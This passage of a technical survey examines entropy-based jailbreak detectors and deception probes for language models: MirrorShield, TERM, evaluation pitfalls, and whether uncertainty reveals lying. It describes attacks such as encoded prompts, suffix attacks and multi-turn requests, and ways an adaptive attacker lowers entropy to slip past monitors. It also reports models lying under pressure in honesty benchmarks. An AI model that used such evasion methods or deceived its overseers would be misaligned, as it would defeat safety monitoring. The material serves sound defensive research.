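The lens can also give misleading results at earlier layers, because the output matrix fits the hidden states of the last layer and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. A flat distribution at layer 4 may mean only that the matrix doesn't suit that layer. Nikolenko and colleagues suggest a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. They don't claim that their entropy measures missing knowledge.

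### Attention entropy and mirror prompts

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the usual type of language model, combines information from different tokens. At each layer, every token assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and several attention heads do this in parallel. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MirrorShield*, give the standard formula for one head:

a(i, j) = softmax(q(i) · k(j) / √d)

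Here q(i) is a vector computed from token i, k(j) is one computed from token j, d is the number of entries in each vector, and the softmax runs over j. The weights for each token i add up to 1, so Shannon's formula applies to them. The entropy is near 0 if almost all the weight is on one token and high if it is spread over many.

Pu and colleagues average the attention weights over all the heads and calculate the entropy at each token. They interpret high entropy as uncertainty, but a token may draw on many others because the text requires it, as when a model adds up a list of numbers. This makes the raw value hard to interpret. Their defence, MirrorShield, compares each prompt with harmless "mirrors".

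A mirror is a sentence with about the same length and grammatical structure as the prompt, but with different and harmless content. A fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model writes the candidates. GPT-4o then checks their length, grammar and sentiment, and the program keeps the first five that pass. For a prompt p and two mirrors m1 and m2, the score is:

RIU = |H(m1) − H(m2)| / |H(p) − H(m1)|

RIU stands for "relative input uncertainty". Each difference is an average over token positions. Suppose the two mirrors differ by 0.20 nats. A harmless prompt that differs from the first mirror by 0.22 nats then scores 0.91, while a jailbreak that differs by 0.60 nats scores 0.33.

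When the score is below the threshold, MirrorShield has the model simplify the prompt and consider questions such as whether it involves sensitive topics, rather than refuse. It repeats this until the score passes the threshold, then lets the model answer.

### Results for MirrorShield

The 2026 version of the paper (Pu, Li and colleagues) tests ten attacks on three open models, with GPT-4o as the judge. SafeDecoding, which changes how the model picks its tokens, was the best of the other defences. The table gives average attack success rates.

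| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SafeDecoding | MirrorShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 31.5% | 27.7% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 73.4% | 64.5% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.7% | 64.4% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

Most of the benefit over having no defence is also available from SafeDecoding, which doesn't use attention entropy.

The mirrors have to match the prompt closely. When the researchers dropped the length requirement, all six attacks in that test succeeded as often as they had with no defence, which the researchers attribute to the comparison needing sentences with the same number of tokens. Dropping the grammar requirement raised the success rate of GCG, the machine-optimised suffix attack, from 0 to 18.5% on Llama 2 and 53.9% on Vicuna. A jailbreak with an unusual structure may be hard to mirror, so a low score could partly reflect a poor match. Harmless prompts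 in the same formats would help to test this.

Accuracy is also sensitive to the threshold. On 100 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks with Llama 2, it peaked at 97% (6 errors) with a threshold of 0.80 and fell to 75% (50 errors) at 0.90. Raising the threshold can only flag more prompts, so at least 44 of the harmless prompts must have scored between 0.80 and 0.90. Slightly different harmless prompts could therefore produce many false alarms even at the best threshold. The 97% also comes from the same 200 prompts the researchers used to choose that threshold.

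False alarms do less harm here than in a system that blocks prompts, because the model still answers. Llama 2's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 69.6% to 68.6% on AlpacaEval and from 92.5% to 91.2% on VicunaEval. The effect on borderline requests is unknown, because neither benchmark consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest.

The method reportedly increases generation time per token by about 6%. This seems low, since another large model writes several mirrors and GPT-4o checks them before the answer begins. Time per generated token may leave out much of that preparation.

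### Attention entropy during generation

The defence TERM (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's attention while writing with its attention while reading the prompt, so it doesn't need mirrors. TERM calculates the attention entropy of each head and then averages the results, whereas MirrorShield averages the heads' attention weights before calculating entropy. If two heads each attend to a single but different token, TERM's value is 0. MirrorShield's is 0.693 nats, because averaging gives each token a weight of 0.5. MirrorShield therefore counts differences between heads as uncertainty.

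TERM divides each entropy by its maximum, ln K for K tokens, so the values run from 0 to 1. At one chosen layer, it records the average over the last part of the prompt, H(base), and then the average over the most recent tokens at each step of generation, H(t). The deviation is:

ΔH(t) = H(t) − H(base) − δ

The margin δ allows for small, harmless increases. A positive deviation means the model's attention has become more diffuse than it was at the end of the prompt.

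The program divides the deviation by its typical recent size and converts the result into an activation between 0 and 1. It then keeps a running average of the activations, C(t), so a lasting deviation has more effect than a brief one. Because of the division, a steady increase of 0.01 and a steady increase of 0.3 eventually produce the same activation, unless the increase is below a minimum set in the formula. The signal therefore depends mostly on whether attention stays more diffuse, and much less on how much more diffuse it is.

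TERM uses this signal to change the model's computation. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state. At the chosen layer, TERM multiplies the update for the most recent tokens by:

ω(t) = 1 − β C(t), limited to the range from −1 to 1

If β is 2, for example, a C(t) of 0.1 reduces the update to 80% of its size, 0.5 removes it, and 0.75 reverses it at half strength. The multiplier doesn't push the model in a fixed direction towards refusal. Dang and colleagues describe C(t) as a control signal, not a label of harmfulness, because harmless answers can also produce lasting deviations.

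### Results for TERM

Dang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the average share of attacks that failed and the average share of harmless prompts that got no substantive answer. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OKTest, a similar test set.

| Model | Attacks blocked, no defence | Attacks blocked, TERM | Harmless prompts unanswered, no defence | Harmless prompts unanswered, TERM |
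|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.7% | 63.3% | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44.6% | 87.0% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.7% | 68.4% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.7% | 79.1% | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 84.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The main comparison with seven other defences used the first three models, and TERM had the best averages on all three. It helped much less on most of the other models. On Qwen3 14B, it more than doubled the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered, and on Qwen3 8B it made little difference to either figure.

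TERM seems to do little damage in ordinary use. On AlpacaEval, answers from the three main models with TERM beat answers from the same models without it 48.8% to 51.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 kept 94.3% of its normal speed with TERM.

Removing one component at a time on Llama 3.1 8B shows what each contributes.

| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.0% | 1.4% |
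| No comparison with the prompt | 93.7% | 77.8% |
| No accumulation over time | 94.0% | 83.4% |
| No division by recent size | 40.9% | 4.6% |
| No reversal of the update | 41.7% | 3.3% |

Weakening the layer's update without reversing it blocked hardly more attacks than no defence. Strong intervention at the wrong time stops the model from answering almost anything, so the entropy signal is needed to limit the intervention to the right prompts, and this requires the comparison with the prompt. Both measures may also include incoherent text, which would block an attack but fail to answer a harmless prompt.

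The results for Cipher, the attack that uses a supposed code, look inconsistent. Without a defence, the three main models blocked 0% of Cipher prompts, but the nine other models blocked 91% to 99%. Llama 3.1 blocked 99% with the version of TERM that lacks reversal, even though that version blocked fewer prompts than no defence did on most other attack types. The undefended runs may have used different prompts or settings, although the paper describes them as matched. Leaving out Cipher doesn't change the main conclusion for Llama 3.1, because the average share of prompts blocked across the other six attacks still rises from 44.5% to 96.7%.

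To choose which layer to monitor, Dang and colleagues measured how well attention entropy separated harmful requests from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best AUROC values were close to 1 and came mostly from early to middle layers, but the best layer varied between models. Maths problems differ from harmful requests in topic, format and length, so this test can help to choose a layer but is weak evidence of how well the signal detects harm. The results on XSTest and OKTest are better evidence because those prompts resemble harmful ones. Dang and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to the defence, and attacks spread over several conversation turns, to future work.

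## Testing whether an entropy detector would work in use

A high AUROC doesn't show that a jailbreak detector will work in use. Most studies measure AUROC on a test set with similar numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but a provider has to run the detector at one threshold, on traffic that is almost entirely harmless, against attacks that nobody has labelled yet.

### False alarms when jailbreaks are rare

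Suppose a provider receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector that catches 90% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of the other prompts raises 900 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so under 2% of its alarms are correct. On a test set of 1,000 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 50 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

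Even if the detector caught every jailbreak, still only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would leave 999 false alarms and raise that share to 47%. How low the rate has to be depends on what an alarm does. A rate of 5% is far too high for most products if an alarm blocks the prompt, but it may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the prompt to a slower second check, which would then run on about 51,000 prompts instead of a million.

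### Catch rates at a low false positive rate

AUROC averages the catch rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector that catches nothing at those rates can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a perplexity filter, on four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and twelve families of jailbreak. MTK tracks, layer by layer, how a prompt's hidden states rank among those of harmless and malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of reference prompts, and HiddenDetect looks for refusal-related patterns in hidden states. The table gives averages over the twelve families for Llama 2 7B Chat, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

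| Detector | AUROC | Caught at a 5% target | Caught at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity in windows | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The perplexity filter had by far the lowest AUROC, yet at a target false positive rate of 1% it caught more attacks than MTK or HiddenDetect. It caught every prompt from SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to the request, but did much worse on fluent attacks. MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on the SAA prompts but caught none of them at the 1% target. It caught 11.4% of them at an actual false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. MTK gave the SAA prompts very similar scores, so a small change in the threshold could take it from catching hardly any of them to catching nearly all.

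### Harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and successful jailbreaks

A test set's positive label can mean that the prompt asks for something harmful, that it is a jailbreak attempt, or that the model gave a harmful answer. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that these three meanings can differ widely. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, wrote a plain and a jailbreak version of each, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer them. Their score comes from a classifier trained to recognise harmful intent from the model's attention.

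The jailbreak versions raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 27%, while the score's AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 harmful requests in jailbreak form, the AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220, meaning that successful attacks usually scored as less harmful than failed ones. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Its catch rate was therefore 35% across all attempts but only 15% for the attacks that worked.

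A classifier trained on the outcomes, using the same attention features, reached an AUROC of 0.930, so the internal signals did contain information about success. With only 27 successes these figures are imprecise, but the reversal also appeared with several other internal measurements, including one based on refusal logits. Perplexity was uninformative, with an AUROC for success of 0.487 on 350 jailbreak prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak.

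An entropy detector could fail in a similar way, since entropy can be low for jailbreaks that work every time. A study can only find out whether it does by generating answers and reporting successful attacks separately.

Those answers then need reliable labels. Gao (2026) points out in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every paper in this field gets its success rate from an automated judge. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a HarmBench-based judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore report how many attack prompts each detector caught, not how much harm it prevented. In Luo and colleagues' study, a second judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the AUROC stayed at 0.220.

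Labelling each prompt's harm separately from its form also helps. The BELLS benchmark, described in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, grades each prompt as benign, borderline or harmful, and separately records whether it is a direct request or a jailbreak.

### Length, topic and style

Summed surprisal can separate short refusals from long answers by length alone. Scoring the same number of tokens in every answer removes this effect. Researchers can also test for it by training a classifier on length alone. Luo and colleagues did this for their prompts and got an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.62, so length explained little of their result.

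A difference in style between harmful and harmless prompts can also make a detector look better than it is. In another test, Luo and colleagues encoded the harmful prompts in schemes such as base64, which turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits, and left the harmless ones in plain language. The entropy of the characters in the prompt, calculated without any language model, then separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.997, compared with 0.513 on unencoded prompts. Luo and colleagues' own score had also been detecting the encoding, since its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 when only the harmful prompts were encoded and fell to about 0.5 when both groups were.

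Ordinary datasets have subtler marks of this kind. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of prompts, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A classifier can label prompts from those eleven datasets correctly just by recognising the source. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. An entropy detector might likewise respond to the differences between a chat log and a list of test requests. The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts that match the attacks in topic, length and format. Using such prompts, Nikolenko and colleagues found that their entropy trends performed below chance on JailbreakBench.

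### Setting the threshold on separate data

Researchers can also make a useless detector look useful by trying many settings and reporting the best result. If a detector assigns random scores to 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts, its AUROC will average 0.5, but the best of 20 independent tries will average about 0.61. Entropy detectors have many settings to choose, including the temperature, the layer, the number of tokens, the clustering threshold and whether high or low entropy counts as suspicious. Researchers need to fix these settings before they look at the test data.

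The harmless prompts used to set the threshold also have to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied those thresholds to ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts. MTK's actual false positive rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model, and the perplexity filter's was 12.2% to 17.4%. At 27.2%, the provider in the earlier example would get about 272,000 false alarms.

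Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but it cut MTK's average catch rate on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% catch rate was high partly because the detector was flagging far more than 5% of real traffic. Equally small samples from ToxicChat gave lower false positive rates, so the small number of Dolly prompts wasn't the main cause of the high false positive rate.

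A threshold set on one source can raise more false alarms on another, even a similar one. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which deals with email filters, set a threshold for 1% false alarms on legitimate emails from one collection and got 2.1% on another. A threshold can also miss more attacks when the source changes. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, a threshold set on one source's harmless prompts caught only 3% of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, while the best threshold for that data would have caught 25%.

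### New attacks and other models

To test whether a detector works on unfamiliar data, Fomin trained probes on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. Across four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. False alarms also rose. Probes classified 99.2% of held-out Enron emails as harmless when the training data included other Enron emails, but 82.6% when it included none. Seven standard methods for improving transfer made almost no difference.

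Results on one model don't reliably predict results on another. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes caught 98.9% of one set of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, but on Qwen 3.5 2B they caught none. At Tehabsim and colleagues' 5% target, MTK caught 95.6% of AutoDAN prompts on Llama 3 and 10.8% on Mistral, and averaging over attack families hides failures of this size.

Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's reference prompts can reduce its detection of other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with SAA-style ones, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

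The random seed also matters. Among 50 seeds, the ones in MTK's published configuration gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't conclude why, but they recommend reporting results over several draws of the reference data. A detector that samples answers would also need its sampling repeated.

### Detectors as hypothesis tests

Thresholds often come with no statistical guarantee at all. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, treats each alarm as the rejection of a null hypothesis, namely that the prompt is benign. The test assumes that a benign prompt and its benign paraphrases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. The original prompt is then equally likely to take any rank among them. With n paraphrases, the standard p-value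 for such a test is:

p = (1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high as the prompt) / (n + 1)

A benign prompt scores higher than all 19 paraphrases at most one time in 20, so flagging only prompts that do keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, however the detector works.

Punjabi audited five production classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on 150 benign anchor prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of benign paraphrases. The p-values should be evenly spread if the assumption holds, but they were far from even. These anchors are meant to look dangerous, so rejection rates on everyday traffic would probably be lower.

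Punjabi's correction, which gives each prompt its own threshold, reduced the false positive rate to 11–23%, but it also reduced detection on JailbreakBench from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 detected 42%. The other four classifiers detected 10–14%, which is no better than their false positive rates on harmless prompts.

Part of this loss may come from comparing a prompt with its own paraphrases. A paraphrased jailbreak is usually still harmful, so if the threshold depends on paraphrases of the incoming prompt, a detector that scores every version highly won't necessarily score the original highest. Punjabi also proposes a split-conformal variant, which would avoid this problem if it takes its threshold from a separate set of benign examples, as such methods normally do.

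An entropy score could go through the same test if the tester decides in advance whether high or low entropy is suspicious and gives every version of the prompt the same temperature, token limit and number of samples. Ties would be a problem, because the entropy of five answers sorted into refusals and compliance can take only three values. If the prompt and all 19 paraphrases score 0, the p-value is 1, and the test misses a jailbreak that works every time. The test would also take a lot of computation, since five answers for each of 20 versions makes 100 answers per prompt. A score based on the first output token would need only 20 short runs.

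The paraphrases also have to be exchangeable with what people type. Suppose a paraphrasing model tidies up each prompt, which lowers its entropy by 0.1 nats, and nothing else affects the score. Every original would then score higher than its paraphrases, and the test would flag every harmless prompt. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) addresses a related problem by paraphrasing all inputs, including the one under test, which restores exchangeability under the paper's assumptions. Even then, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that flags 5% of prompts at random would satisfy it.

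### Attackers who know the score

Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector, so their catch rates may be higher than they would be in use. Fomin likewise warns that doing well on unfamiliar datasets does not show that a detector can withstand an attacker who adapts.

Entropy is a weak defense against an attacker who knows the detector, because a model can produce a harmful answer with low entropy. Once a jailbreak works more than half the time, making it more reliable lowers the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying. The attacker can therefore try to lower the entropy and keep the harmful content, whereas evading a filter that checks the answer requires disguising that content. Chen and colleagues' first-token detector, for example, fell to slightly below chance against an attacker with full knowledge. How hard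 other entropy scores are to evade is largely untested.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences look stronger than they are when tested against fixed attacks or attacks that use little computing power. Its adaptive attacks, some of which were carried out by people, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. An evaluation should therefore state what the attacker knew about the model, the score and the threshold, and how many attempts and how much computation the attacker was allowed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which sets out a protocol for a related problem, also measures the miss rate, how much useful work the system still does, and the overhead of running the monitor. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests defences against an adversary who knows them, and identifies the one defence it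 could not test this way within its budget.

The most important result is the share of attempts that both evade the detector and produce a harmful answer. The separate rates for evasion and harmful answers aren't enough to calculate it. If 80% of attempts evade the detector and 50% produce a harmful answer, anywhere from 30% to 50% may do both. Evaluators also have to report the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags everything would catch every attack.

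An attacker who needs many attempts may be easier to detect when those attempts are examined together. At a 5% false positive rate, an account that sends 40 harmless prompts should trigger about two alarms. If the alarms were independent, fewer than one in 10,000 such accounts would trigger ten or more. They may not be independent, however, since a user's unusual writing style could trigger many of them. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes a more general method, which compares the hidden states from a batch of prompts with those from traffic known to be free of attacks. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

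Pooling scores only helps if the individual scores contain some signal. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up suspicion scores over a conversation. The attacks spread a request over several turns, and each turn scored as harmless, so the total never came near the threshold.

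## What output uncertainty reveals about a model's internal state

A jailbreak detector can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. To claim that entropy indicates the model's internal state, for example that it is unsure or lying, is to claim more. This assumes that the internal state changes the output distribution in a recognisable way, and that the change is still recognisable in the entropy, which reduces the whole distribution to one number.

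### The information argument

Let h be the final hidden state at one position, p the next-token distribution that the model calculates from it, and H the entropy of p. Let S be the state an overseer wants to detect, such as whether the model is lying. The mutual information I(S; X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about S. A calculation can't add information about S that its input lacks (the data processing inequality), so:

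I(S; H) ≤ I(S; p) ≤ I(S; h)

Reducing the next-token distribution p to its entropy can discard all the information p carries about the model's internal state S. Suppose S is whether the model is lying, and it lies half the time. When it is honest, it answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Lyon" with probability 0.1, and when it lies, it swaps the two probabilities. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell from p whether the model is lying, so p carries ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about S. The entropy is 0.325 nats in both cases, so it carries no information about S. Going from the hidden state h to p can also lose information, because h may contain something that has no effect on the next token, such as material for a later sentence.

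Semantic entropy is calculated from several complete answers, so it can reflect hidden states computed after the model has read the prompt. A probe on one early hidden state may therefore lack information that the samples contain. The inequality still holds if h stands for all the hidden states that produced the answers, because the random draws add no information about S.

In practice, a probe trained on poor data can use less of the available information than entropy, which needs no training. Sampling still detected wrong answers better than the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues.

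Low entropy is especially ambiguous because a model can produce a well-known fact, a misconception from its training data, a heavily trained refusal and a falsehood it was instructed to give, all with equally low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes how models trained to decline unanswerable questions output "I don't know" with low entropy, which makes these refusals look the same as confident correct answers. As training makes models more likely to output "I don't know", entropy becomes less useful for detecting dishonesty.

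### The state that entropy does track

High entropy is more informative than low entropy, at least for questions with one right answer. If ten sampled answers name five different birthplaces for the same person, the model has no settled answer. When Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer, semantic entropy fell sharply, as it should if it measures whether the model has a settled answer.

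This state also accounted for many mistakes, at least in the models of 2024. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe trained on right and wrong answers can learn to detect any kind of error, whereas semantic entropy can detect only arbitrary ones. Semantic entropy still did better in their tests, so they infer that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds.

Entropy is also easy to apply, since the discrete version works on closed models and needs no labelled errors. A supervised detector needs labelled examples, which people can't always provide because they may not recognise the errors. It also relies on future questions resembling the ones it was trained on.

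Low uncertainty indicates that an answer is true only under further assumptions. Ma and colleagues list two: the training data must match the real distribution of responses, and the model must have learned that distribution without bias. The first assumption fails when most of the text on a subject repeats the same error, because a model can then match its training data perfectly and be confidently wrong.

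### Consistent and confident errors

Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect consistent errors learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation, or cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. A model that reliably pursued a harmful aim would fall into this excluded group. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said that AI failures are most dangerous when the system is "confident and systematic".

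*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured this weakness of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With five answers sampled per question, average semantic entropy was 0.060 when the model was right and 0.115 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on hidden states. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which reduces variety, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the low AUROC, because Liu's result on the same test was similarly weak at a temperature of 1.

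A model can make a confident error even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looked at questions that Llama and Gemma models had the knowledge to answer but still got wrong under some prompts. A substantial share of these wrong answers had high token probability and low semantic entropy. Many correct answers had low certainty, so no threshold cleanly separated correct answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) classifies errors by the same two factors, knowledge and certainty. It measures certainty by the probability of the chosen token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

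The problem may get worse as models grow. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors that vary between samples become much rarer in larger models, while errors repeated in every sample stay about as frequent or increase. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying and 10 repeated errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model makes fewer errors, but half of them are repeated, compared with a quarter for the small model.

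All four types of detector in that study struggled with repeated errors, so looking inside the model does not fully solve the problem either. Adding hidden states from a second model helped most. Different models often make different repeated errors, so the second model can provide information the first lacks.

### False claims that follow from earlier ones

A model can also become confident in its errors within a single answer. Suppose a biography wrongly gives Vienna as someone's birthplace. The model may have been unsure about the city, but once "Vienna" is in the text, a Viennese school is a natural continuation, so a false claim about the person's schooling can have low entropy.

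Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that detectors based only on a model's own output distribution are blind to much of this. The argument compares the model's next-token distribution p with the distribution q of a stronger model, called the oracle. For each possible token x, the disagreement is:

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

Averaged over tokens drawn from p, its square splits into two parts:

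E[δ²] = KL(p ‖ q)² + Var(δ)

The first part is the squared average disagreement. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement varies between tokens. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the risk is 0 when the oracle assigns the same probabilities and 1.21 when it assigns 0.9 and 0.1, but the model's entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases.

Risk is defined using a second model, so it can't be calculated from the first model alone. It could still rise and fall with the first model's entropy, and the two do rise together at the first false claim in an answer. Entropy then lost half of its rise in less than one token, whereas risk took three to five tokens.

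The direct test of semantic entropy used long answers from four Qwen3 models, and a version of Claude checked the claims against the web. The table compares the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it.

| Model | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, later false claims | First false claims | Later false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
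| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the earlier ones nearly four to one overall. "Blind" is still too strong a word for this result, because the comparison includes only false claims and a detector has to separate false claims from true ones. If true claims at the same point in an answer averaged 0.05, for example, a score of 0.167 would still be a useful warning. Chakrabarti doesn't claim to outperform any detector and leaves a direct comparison open.

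A second experiment suggests that the hidden disagreement matters. Chakrabarti used the oracle to reduce risk during generation while keeping the average disagreement fixed, and the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. The weaker model could not do this alone, because the method relies on information from the stronger model running alongside it.

### Lying

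A lie, unlike an error, contradicts what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to get someone to accept that statement as true. The test estimates a model's belief by asking a neutral question, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. A model can lie by this definition without being uncertain.

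Lying could raise entropy if many false answers would serve equally well. A model that names a country's true capital every time has an entropy of 0, while one that picks evenly among five wrong cities has an entropy of 1.609 nats. The difference disappears if the model always tells the same lie or if the question allows only one false answer.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) examined this with Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. In the simplest, the model answered factual questions under a system prompt with instructions either to be honest or to give a false answer. The other two covered role play and statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Kumar trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of each answer and used the logit lens to measure entropy at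 the same layers.

Entropy was higher for deceptive answers in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and lower in the other six. The difference in means ranged from −0.98 to 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the largest difference corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.76, and nine of the twelve AUROCs are below 0.64.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the factual questions. When Kumar removed whatever was correlated with entropy from the hidden states, the AUROC fell by at most 0.004 on any dataset, so the probes were using something other than entropy.

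This is weaker evidence about the model's actual output. In eight of the twelve combinations, average entropy was between 10.7 and 11.9. If the values are in nats, that is close to the maximum of 12.5 for Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 262,000 tokens, so the lens was probably a poor fit for those layers. The measurement closest to the actual output came from the factual questions with the 4B model, where the best probe used layer 33 of 34. Entropy there was higher for deceptive answers, at 3.02 compared with 2.40. That agrees with a 2024 workshop paper by Dombrowski and Corlouer which, according to Kumar, found higher-entropy token distributions when models lied.

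The probes also have a serious weakness. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers to factual questions contained the right answer, because the model hadn't followed the instruction to lie. The probe scored just as well on these as on real lies, so it seems to have detected the instruction rather than the lie. Asking the 27B model to answer in the style of a pirate or a poet, for example, cut the average AUROC to 0.485. Training the probes on four such styles raised it to 0.983 on four others. Probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another. For example, the 27B probe for factual questions scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs.

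### Token confidence and reported belief

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested signals from the model's output, including in cases where nobody told the model to lie. The main models were Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Two of the tests, DeceptionBench and MASK, put models under pressure or gave them conflicting incentives. A separate model read each answer, its reasoning and the correct response, then labelled the answer deceptive or not. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.916).

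After each answer, the model reported how likely the answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly it could defend that answer (commitment). The researchers also averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, which gave a measure of confidence that is related to surprisal but isn't an entropy.

When the prompt didn't ask for falsehoods, low reported belief detected Qwen's deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.884 on DeceptionBench and 0.864 on MASK. The figures for GLM were 0.716 and 0.825. Average token probability was a weaker detector for both models. It did better than reported belief for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, but that result depends on only 33 deceptive answers. The average includes tokens from the reasoning and confidence reports as well as the answer, which could hide a signal confined to the answer.

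Reported belief was fairly hard to manipulate by prompting. When the researchers told Qwen to lie and to report the highest confidence it could justify, its average commitment on one set of ethical dilemmas rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while its reported belief fell from 0.073 to 0.054. A text-only measure can therefore reveal something about deception that token confidence misses, but it relies on the model's own report, which may not match any internal belief.

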